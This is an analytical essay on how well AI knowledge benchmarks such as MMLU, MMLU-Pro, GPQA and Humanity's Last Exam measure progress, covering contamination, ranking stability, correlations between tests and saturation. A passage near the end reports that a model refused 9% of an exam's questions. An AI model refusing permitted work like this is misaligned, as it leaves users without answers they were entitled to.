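Practice matters more when we ask how efficiently developers use computing. When models had equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computing shrank to about a sixth of its original size. But this comparison leaves out a practical advantage of newer models, which tend to have fewer parameters and train on more text. Llama 3 8B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B with similar training computing, and it costs much less to run.

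### Whether rankings outlast scores

Even if scores are inflated, a benchmark may still put models in the right order. The best evidence comes from image recognition. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks on which models name the object in a picture, by following the original procedures (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones.

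In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' website, Moritz Hardt concludes from such results that accuracy often changes from one dataset to another, even when the two are similar, but rankings usually carry over. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. One example of rankings carrying over comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

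Those models had all trained on the same data, whereas language models train on different data. Hardt thinks this threatens their rankings, because a worse model could rank above a better one if it "crammed better for the test".

The MMLU-CF results seem to support the use of rankings. The top five models kept the places they had on MMLU, and no model moved by more than seven places, though Zhao and colleagues emphasise the changes in order. The rank correlation between MMLU and MMLU-CF, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.98. But the models' MMLU scores range from 37.9% to 92.3%, so almost any test would separate the best from the worst. Both tests are also multiple-choice, so a model trained for one was also prepared for the other.

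Equal practice is a harder test of the rankings. In the study of 56 models, models moved an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K after equal practice, and one moved 21 places on GSM8K. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, though the benchmarks did not include MMLU and no model had more than 14 billion parameters. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

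Without practice, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. Even benchmarks in the same field often disagreed, and τ between the two maths tests was only 0.55. After every model trained on material from each benchmark's training set, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement about 88% of the time, and τ between the maths tests rose to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. So rankings of language models carry over fairly well from one test to another, but only if the models are equally prepared, which ordinary leaderboards don't ensure.

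A reliable ranking would be enough to choose between two models. A measure of progress also needs scores with a fixed meaning, because people want to know whether a model has reached a certain level, such as an expert's. On MMLU, o1 scored above the estimated expert level. Its 80.3% on MMLU-CF could be above or below expert level, depending on how well experts would do on those questions.

Measuring progress also means comparing old models with new ones, and preparation distorts this comparison most. ImageNet's training set stayed the same from year to year, but developers of language models have added more and more test-like material to their training data. Outside researchers could correct for this by training every model on the same practice material before the test. They can't do this for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and o1, which set MMLU's later records, because OpenAI and Google have kept the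 weights private.

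## What does a knowledge score say about wider capability?

MMLU includes multiple-choice questions about virology, which few people need a model to answer. Its makers called the test informative because they thought a model had to be knowledgeable, well-rounded and good at solving problems to do well on it. If they were right, models that do well on MMLU should also do well on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning.

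### How closely benchmarks agree

On the whole, models that lead on one benchmark do lead on others. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this while looking into something else. They suspected that many tests of AI safety really measure how capable a model is in general, so they first needed a measure of general capability. They made one from 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of school mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning:

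1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component.
4. Use each model's value on that sum as its capabilities score.

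Mixtral 8x22B, a large model for its day, came out at 4.85, Llama 3 8B at 1.10 and the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B at −7.56. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

These percentages sound like a discovery about the structure of ability, but they mostly restate the average correlation. If every pair of b benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

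share = (1 + (b − 1) × r)/b

Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks for the chat models. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 70.2%, almost exactly the published share. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests meant to measure the same thing.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even larger share, 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. MMLU had a slightly higher weight than the other four, and its correlation with the component works out at about 0.98, though this is inflated because MMLU is itself a fifth of the component. Between mid-2023 and early 2025, anyone who knew a model's MMLU score could have guessed its other four scores fairly well.

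Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer and more varied tests, including some in which models operate a computer or answer questions about videos. MMLU was too old to include.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of first component (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3 |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8 |
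| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |
| Krakauer, trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Made in 2023 or later | About 50 |

Epoch AI's share is the lowest but may still be too high, because many models lacked scores on some tests. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test GPQA, had the highest weight, but the other large weights were close to it. So a test of scientific questions summarized the whole set about as well as a test of programming did.

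In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation agree on which of two models is better about 77% of the time. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories, which correspond to agreement about 80% and 75% of the time. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

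### Why the scores move together

None of this shows that knowledge makes models better at other things. Suppose knowledge has no effect on programming, but a model's scores on both depend on the resources used to build it (computing power, text and skilled staff). If each score has a correlation of 0.85 with those resources, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, with each other, which is close to Epoch AI's median. But among models built with the same resources, the correlation will be zero.

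The cause of the correlation between knowledge and programming scores hardly matters for prediction as long as developers keep improving everything at once, but it matters a great deal if the knowledge score is a goalpost. If developers find a way to raise that score alone, programming ability won't rise with it, and anyone who relies on the old correlation will be misled. Training on the test task is a mild example of this, since it seems to have raised newer models' MMLU scores mainly by making them better at multiple choice.

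Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. Others replied that scores could correlate because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities. Krakauer separates the undisputed fact that scores correlate from the claim that a single capacity causes this. In people the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, less than in most of the studies of AI models.

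With AI models, researchers can at least check some candidates for the common cause. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked at model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 puzzle tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size.

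Kearns argues that the general factor in such data is illusory and best explained as a stand-in for model size. The evidence for this is mixed. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, but size explained only 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns added size to the analysis and also allowed for the S-shaped relation between ability and score, the general factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Allowing for the S-shape alone gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split came from that adjustment to the scores, and adding size made almost no difference.

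Krakauer controlled for release date instead, because newer models are better at nearly everything, which produces correlations even if nothing else connects the tests. Removing the trend over time from each benchmark reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but MMLU's correlations with the other four tests were still between 0.76 and 0.79. Models with unusually high MMLU scores for their date also tended to be unusually good at mathematics and programming, which is the best evidence here that a knowledge score is informative. It doesn't show the cause, since a developer with more money than its rivals can be ahead of the trend on every test.

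(Krakauer also reports that most correlations turn negative once the general component is taken out, with a mean of −0.24, and reads this as a sign of trade-offs between specialised abilities. But subtracting a component that weights five tests about equally leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model. That alone produces a mean correlation of about −0.25.)

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well models do at everything, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers invest in improving each of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in the next-largest component of its data. Models with high values on this component tend to do well on tasks where they act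 as agents, and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI acknowledges that the component was only borderline statistically significant.

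### Whether any test can stand for general ability

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues argue that general ability can't be inferred from any benchmark. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything. It has rooms for carrots and for things found on a wall. At the end, Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

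The paper argues that a benchmark can't contain a general ability because it is a finite collection of particular items, made by particular people. It also argues that the items aren't chosen to be representative of that ability. If the tasks were meant to measure general abilities, one would expect a theory of those abilities to guide the choice, but the paper finds "samples of convenience", put together from whatever was available. It contrasts them with early benchmarks for speech recognition and machine translation, which tested a job that people wanted a computer to do.

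A finite test can still be representative. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because pollsters know who can vote and can select people at random. The second part of the argument is stronger, because nobody has a list of all knowledge from which to draw questions. MMLU fits the description fairly well. Students collected its questions from free websites, and its 57 subjects reflect what people happen to set exams in.

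This is a serious problem for the MMLU paper, which inferred general ability from the range of subjects its test covered. It matters less for the evidence from correlations, which doesn't depend on how the questions were chosen. Even a test about carrots would be informative if models that did well on it also did well on everything else. But someone has to keep checking that they do, and each check establishes the correlation only for the models and tasks it includes.

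A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists look for scores that agree with those on other tests of the same ability and agree less with those on tests of different abilities. Correlations of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories support using a knowledge test as a guide to general capability. But because the two figures are close, they are weak evidence that the test measures knowledge in particular.

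In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark makers deal with such questions. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark and read them in detail.

| What the paper did | Share of 445 (%) |
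|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2 |
| Gave some evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 |
| Compared the results with other tests of similar abilities | 35.2 |
| Compared models with people | 32.4 |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0 |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10 |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned something with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. The percentages are rough, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nearly half of these papers gave readers no reason to think that the score means what its name suggests, even though a claim that the design reflected users' needs could count as evidence. A missing argument doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid.

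Bean and colleagues consider the school mathematics test GSM8K a generally valid measure of how well models solve grade-school problems, but they are doubtful about treating its score as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, an MMLU score is a decent measure of how well models answer exam questions in 57 subjects, but it is more doubtful as a measure of expertise in law or medicine.

### Right once and right every time

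MMLU counts one answer per question and reports the average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) argues that such averages hide how often good models fail at easy things. It presents 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

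The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Under the strict rule, they passed 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Under a lenient rule that required only one success in four attempts, they passed every family, so they could do all of these tasks but not every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two pass rates ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

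The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random mistakes would produce. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time, so it would fail about 52 of the 136 families. The top models failed about 19. They got about 65 of the 2,176 answers wrong, an average of three or four per failed family. The mistakes cluster on certain tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers were failures to see something in a picture. Someone who learned which tasks these are could avoid many of the failures.

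Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if a failure on it would look absurd and at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, but they do show that a model can be highly accurate without being fully reliable.

A knowledge test is badly suited to measuring reliability, because the differences that matter are at the very top of the scale. If mistakes are random, a model that is right 99% of the time gets 16 answers in a row right 85% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time does so 98% of the time. On MMLU these two models would be less than a point apart. The wording of the prompt can change a score by more than that, and errors in the answer key lower a model's score by several times as much.

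### Knowledge as a tenth of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the MMLU paper, gives knowledge a weight of 10% in its score for artificial general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The score covers ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how human test scores group together. An AI that can do all the tasks scores 100%.

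| Ability | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
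| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense, science, social science and history. It lost marks only on culture, which includes current affairs. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 added, one came from general knowledge. A pure knowledge test would have missed nearly all of the progress between the two models. (MMLU would have caught more of it, since some of its subjects need calculation and reasoning. It also asks for professional knowledge, while this definition asks only for what an educated adult is likely to know.)

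Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means learning something in one conversation and still remembering it days later. They also scored zero for avoiding made-up answers, which is one part of retrieving memories. One test question asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. MMLU can't detect whether a model makes up answers like this, because one of the four options for each question is supposed to be correct and a model isn't penalized for guessing.

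The totals of 27% and 57% depend heavily on choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the proposers had to decide how to weight the abilities, adapt human tests to machines and combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares averages that penalise uneven profiles to different degrees. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, both models would get zero because neither could store memories. Kearns doubts that a theory of how abilities group in people applies to language models at all. The profile is more useful than the total because it shows, whatever the weights, that knowledge was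 close to its maximum when several other abilities had hardly begun to develop.

### Where a knowledge score is a good guide

A knowledge score is a good guide to wider capability when the models being compared are of the same kind, have had similar preparation and are far apart in ability, and when their scores are well above guessing and well below the ceiling. The correlations in published studies come largely from comparisons like this. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. One measure in its data, based on the length of tasks models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

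A standard formula shows how much this matters. If two tests have a correlation r in a wide group of models, and the knowledge scores in a narrower group are only u times as spread out, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = r × u/√(1 − r² + r² × u²)

This assumes that the relation between the tests is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. Here it is for an invented group whose knowledge scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9 with some other test:

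| Standard deviation of knowledge scores (points) | Correlation with the other test |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.90 |
| 7.5 | 0.72 |
| 3.75 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |

The same test can therefore be an excellent guide to the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but nearly useless for choosing between two frontier models released in the same month. This can happen even if the link between knowledge and other abilities stays the same. The test also separates models poorly at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-3's smaller versions all scored close to chance.

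The correlation may have weakened as models specialised, but Krakauer's figures don't establish this. The first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those of the next six months, and then to 64%. The last figure comes from only four models, and random scores for that many models would give about 60%. Scores were also bunching near the top of MMLU by then, which would weaken its correlations even if models weren't specialising.

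Results from agents and long pieces of work are a better reason for caution. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher at Epoch AI described giving AI agents three tasks from the group's own work. They failed all three. By October the group had a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on such work: benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

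The next round, in November, covered six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard expected of employees on any task. The two models in the title roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the work tasks. Among other weaknesses, models settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. These are one small organisation's tasks and standards, and a model can fall short of the standard while saving its users a lot of time. Still, if the index didn't show a gap that large, a single knowledge test is unlikely to show it.

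An overall score can also hide differences between benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the same index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Claude led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Long tasks also require reliability, because a single mistake can spoil the result. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files to work from. Claude Fable 5 had the best results when The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* appeared, but it met every criterion on just 3% of the 91 tasks. A model can do most of the work well and still get a score this low. If a task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each of them 85% of the time, it would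 meet all 20 on about 4% of tasks. An accuracy of 85%, which would look respectable on a knowledge test, would therefore mean failing almost all such tasks if everything had to be right.

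## Have harder exams lasted longer than MMLU?

Models took 39 months to reach 90% on MMLU, and by then researchers were writing harder exams. Three of these became standard: GPQA (2023), MMLU-Pro (2024) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025). Models reached 90% on the first two in less time than on MMLU. They have not reached 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, but a leading evaluator replaced that exam after only 21 months.

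### MMLU-Pro: ten options instead of four

MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and more of them need several steps of reasoning than in MMLU. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, accuracy is typically 16 to 33 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, scored about 88% on MMLU, so the smallest drop in that range would put it at about 72% on MMLU-Pro.

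The extra options explain little of the drop for a model this strong. A model that could answer 84% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score 88% with four options and 85.6% with ten. That is a loss of only 2.4 points, so most of the drop must come from harder questions or more tempting wrong answers. Weaker models lose more because they guess more often. One that scored 60% on MMLU would lose eight points from the extra options alone.

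MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU at first. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the prompt changed scores by about two points, compared with four or five on MMLU. Models did much better on MMLU-Pro when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

That probably shortened the exam's useful life, because OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, only three months later. On the early 2026 leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduces, o1 scores 89.3%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 90.1%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leads with 91.2%. The top fifteen models all scored at least 87%. These results give the exam a score of 0.67 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, just below their threshold for high saturation.

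On a test with 12,000 questions, a gap of about 0.8 points between two such models is already too large to put down to chance, so the leaderboard could still rank them. But o1 came third, ahead of two successors, GPT-5 (87.1%) and GPT-5.2 (87.4%), even though GPT-5 scored three times as high as o1 on Humanity's Last Exam. Differences in how people ran the models may explain the order. Either way, MMLU-Pro had stopped tracking progress if a model from 2024 could outrank most of those from 2025.

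Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro in January 2026 from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. VentureBeat reported that AI companies had long cited the exam in their marketing. Artificial Analysis also removed two other tests at the same time, and the best score on the index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. The drop reflected the change in tests rather than worse models, and it left room for scores to rise again.

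### GPQA: questions that resist a web search

GPQA came out in November 2023, before MMLU-Pro. Experts wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be too hard for people outside the field to answer, even with a search engine.

David Rein and colleagues, who made the test, reported that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the subject answered 65% of questions correctly, or 74% after leaving out clear mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing gives 25%, and the best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%. The human scores are firmer reference points than MMLU's expert estimate, which its makers partly guessed, because they come from people who sat the test.

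Developers usually report results on GPQA's Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis describes it as the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring both experts to be correct removes many questions with a wrong answer key. But the checkers' scores can't serve as the human standard, because the subset includes only questions they got right. OpenAI therefore recruited other experts with PhDs in 2024, and o1 beat them by about eight points.

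In March 2024, four months after GPQA's release, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% on it. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

A test with 198 questions can't separate models well at that level. A model that scores 92% has missed about 16 questions, and the luck of which questions are on the test typically moves its score by two points. Another model would need nearly 97% to be clearly better, which means missing about ten fewer questions. The gap needed could be somewhat smaller if the two models tended to miss the same questions. Greg Burnham dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, which fits this well.

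Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index on 4 September 2026, ten months after Gemini 3 Pro's score, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated". The company said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers released major models, so retirement dates like this one come somewhat after a test has stopped being useful. It still runs GPQA Diamond on new models.

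### Humanity's Last Exam: an exam meant to be the last

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, was one of the senior people on the project. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes.

The final public set has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short, exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives the text of a Roman tombstone in Palmyrene script and asks for a translation.

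Phan and colleagues wrote in their January 2025 paper that they had designed the exam to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". (A closed-ended question has a definite answer that a grader can check.) This differs from the claim that MMLU would be an "enduring" goalpost, because an exam can be the last of its kind and still be short-lived if models master it quickly and nobody can write a harder one. Phan and colleagues seem to have expected roughly that, since they wrote in the same paper that models might well pass 50% by the end of 2025.

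Their forecast of about 50% was about twelve points too high for models working without tools, but roughly right for models using web search and code. Stanford HAI reports that scores on the exam rose 30 points in a year, which would take models without tools from about 8% to about 38%. With tools, some results were close to 50%. In July 2025, xAI reported just over 50% for Grok 4 Heavy, though only on the questions without images. The forecasters paid in 2021 to predict MMLU scores had guessed too low.

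The organisers also claimed less for a high score than MMLU's makers had. MMLU's makers had expected a successful model to be well-rounded and to solve problems like an expert. The organisers wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently or had general intelligence. The newer claim is easier to defend because it means little more than that a high-scoring model is good at questions of this kind.

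A revised paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Its description of the exam drops the word "final" and now reads "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark with broad subject coverage". The paper mostly uses the initials HLE instead of the full name. Its discussion replaces the forecast of 50% with a remark that models often go from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. The organisers now hope that the exam will speed up a move to more open-ended tests.

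Taken literally, the original aim had already failed by then, because Artificial Analysis added a new closed-ended knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, to its index the same month.

### How the filter lowered the first scores

Humanity's Last Exam was hard for the models of 2024 partly because the organisers had used those models to choose the questions. Several leading models tried each question before any person reviewed it. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed to solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions got through. Most of the rest seem to have failed because the models could already answer them.

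This is called adversarial filtering. The table shows the *Nature* paper's scores for models without tools, and the second column is based on Artificial Analysis's list of the models used for filtering.

| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 |
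| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3 | 50 |

The first three scores are lower than a model could get by guessing. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so a model guessing blindly among five options would score up to 4.8%. Because models can score below this, low scores on the exam are a distorted measure of what they know.

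For example, suppose experts submit 1,000 questions. A model always gets 500 right, always gets 300 wrong, and gets the other 200 right half the time, so its accuracy on the whole pool is 60%.

Now we test the model once and keep only the questions it got wrong. These are the 300 it never gets right and about 100 that it missed by chance. When the same model takes this new exam of 400 questions, it will get about half of those 100 right, and its score will fall from 60% to 12.5%.

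Early gains on such an exam look larger than they are. If the next model scores 25%, it will double the record by correctly answering only 50 more of the original 1,000 questions. The organisers similarly warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The filter can also distort comparisons between models. A second model could score the same 60% on the pool by answering 100 of the 300 questions that the first model always misses, and missing 100 that the first model can answer. On the filtered exam, it would get the first of those hundreds right and perhaps half of the unlucky hundred. It would therefore score 37.5%, three times the first model's score, although the two are equally able. For this reason, Artificial Analysis discourages comparing the models used in the filter with any others.

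This second distortion seems to have been small. DeepSeek R1 came out in the same month as the exam and was not used in the filter, but it scored only 8.5%. Claude 4 Sonnet, released some months later, scored 7.8%. If the filter had mainly selected for gaps specific to a few models, these two should have scored much higher. Models of that generation seem to have lacked much the same knowledge, so the filter lowered all of their scores.

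Scores above 20% are harder to explain by the filter. GPT-5 answered more than 600 questions correctly, against about 200 for o1. But GPT-5's developers could have seen the questions, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after the exam separately for this reason. The organisers have a private set of questions that could show whether models had learned the public ones, but they publish no scores for it on their leaderboard.

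More reasoning seems to have helped too. In the *Nature* paper's analysis, accuracy rose by a steady amount each time a model's output doubled in length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The researchers grouped answers by length, and models probably write most on the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

The last column of the table gives calibration error, which the MMLU paper also reported for GPT-3. Each model states how confident it is in its answer, and calibration error is roughly the typical gap between that confidence and the model's actual accuracy. A model that always claims to be 90% sure but is right 8% of the time has an error of 82 points. Calibration error can distinguish models with nearly equal accuracy. On the organisers' leaderboard, the models in second and third place have accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%,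 but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other of 51. A user could rely much more on the stated confidence of the model with the lower error.

### Scores with and without tools

A model without tools has only what it retained from training and what it can work out from that. With a search engine, it can look up facts it didn't learn in training, but it must find good sources, judge them and combine them. With code, it can calculate exactly or check thousands of cases, which helps a lot on an exam that is 41% mathematics.

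Scores with tools are probably closer to what users experience, since many people use models that can search, but they are a worse measure of what a model knows. They also depend on the search engine, the time allowed and what is on the web that month, so scores from different dates may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

| Date | Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
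| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | | 58.7 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 74.2 |

The tool scores up to June come from Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, and Anthropic reported the last one, 74.2%, when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2. Without tools, scores rose 49 points from o1's 8.0% by April 2026. The 66-point difference between o1's score and 74.2% also reflects the use of tools.

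Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on the exam by Phan and colleagues with and without tools. Tools raised its score by 7.9 points, a little under a fifth of the marks it had missed without them. Besides looking things up, the model could run code and repeatedly condense its notes to keep working for up to three million tokens, so not all of the gain came from looking things up.

The organisers had tried to make their questions search-proof. In early 2025 they gave the questions to models with and without search, and flagged any that a model got right only with search. They checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find. But they tested with the search models of the time, such as GPT-4o with search. Later models can follow longer trails and read more sources, so they may find answers that the earlier models missed. GPQA had defined "search-proof"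 by what skilled people could find in about half an hour, and models aren't limited to that either.

The bigger problem is that the answers are online. Zoom AI warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, as well as blogs and papers about it, so scores may be too high unless a developer filters out those pages. This differs from contamination of training data, because a model that had never seen the questions could still look up the answers during the exam. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the transcripts and flag answers that seemed to come from pages about the exam, and it marked confirmed cases as wrong. That should catch most blatant copying, though a blocklist misses unlisted sites.

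Refusals can also make closed-book scores hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in June 2026 and scored 53%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses that often can't score above 91%, even if it could answer every question correctly. The 55.5% in the table comes from Artificial Analysis, which had an older Claude model answer when Fable 5 refused, so that score combines two models' answers.

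### HLE-Diamond

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that the exam's organisers had cleaned up with help from researchers. It presented the change as an upgrade. It had called GPQA Diamond saturated but did not say the same of the old exam, on which the best closed-book scores were still around 55%.

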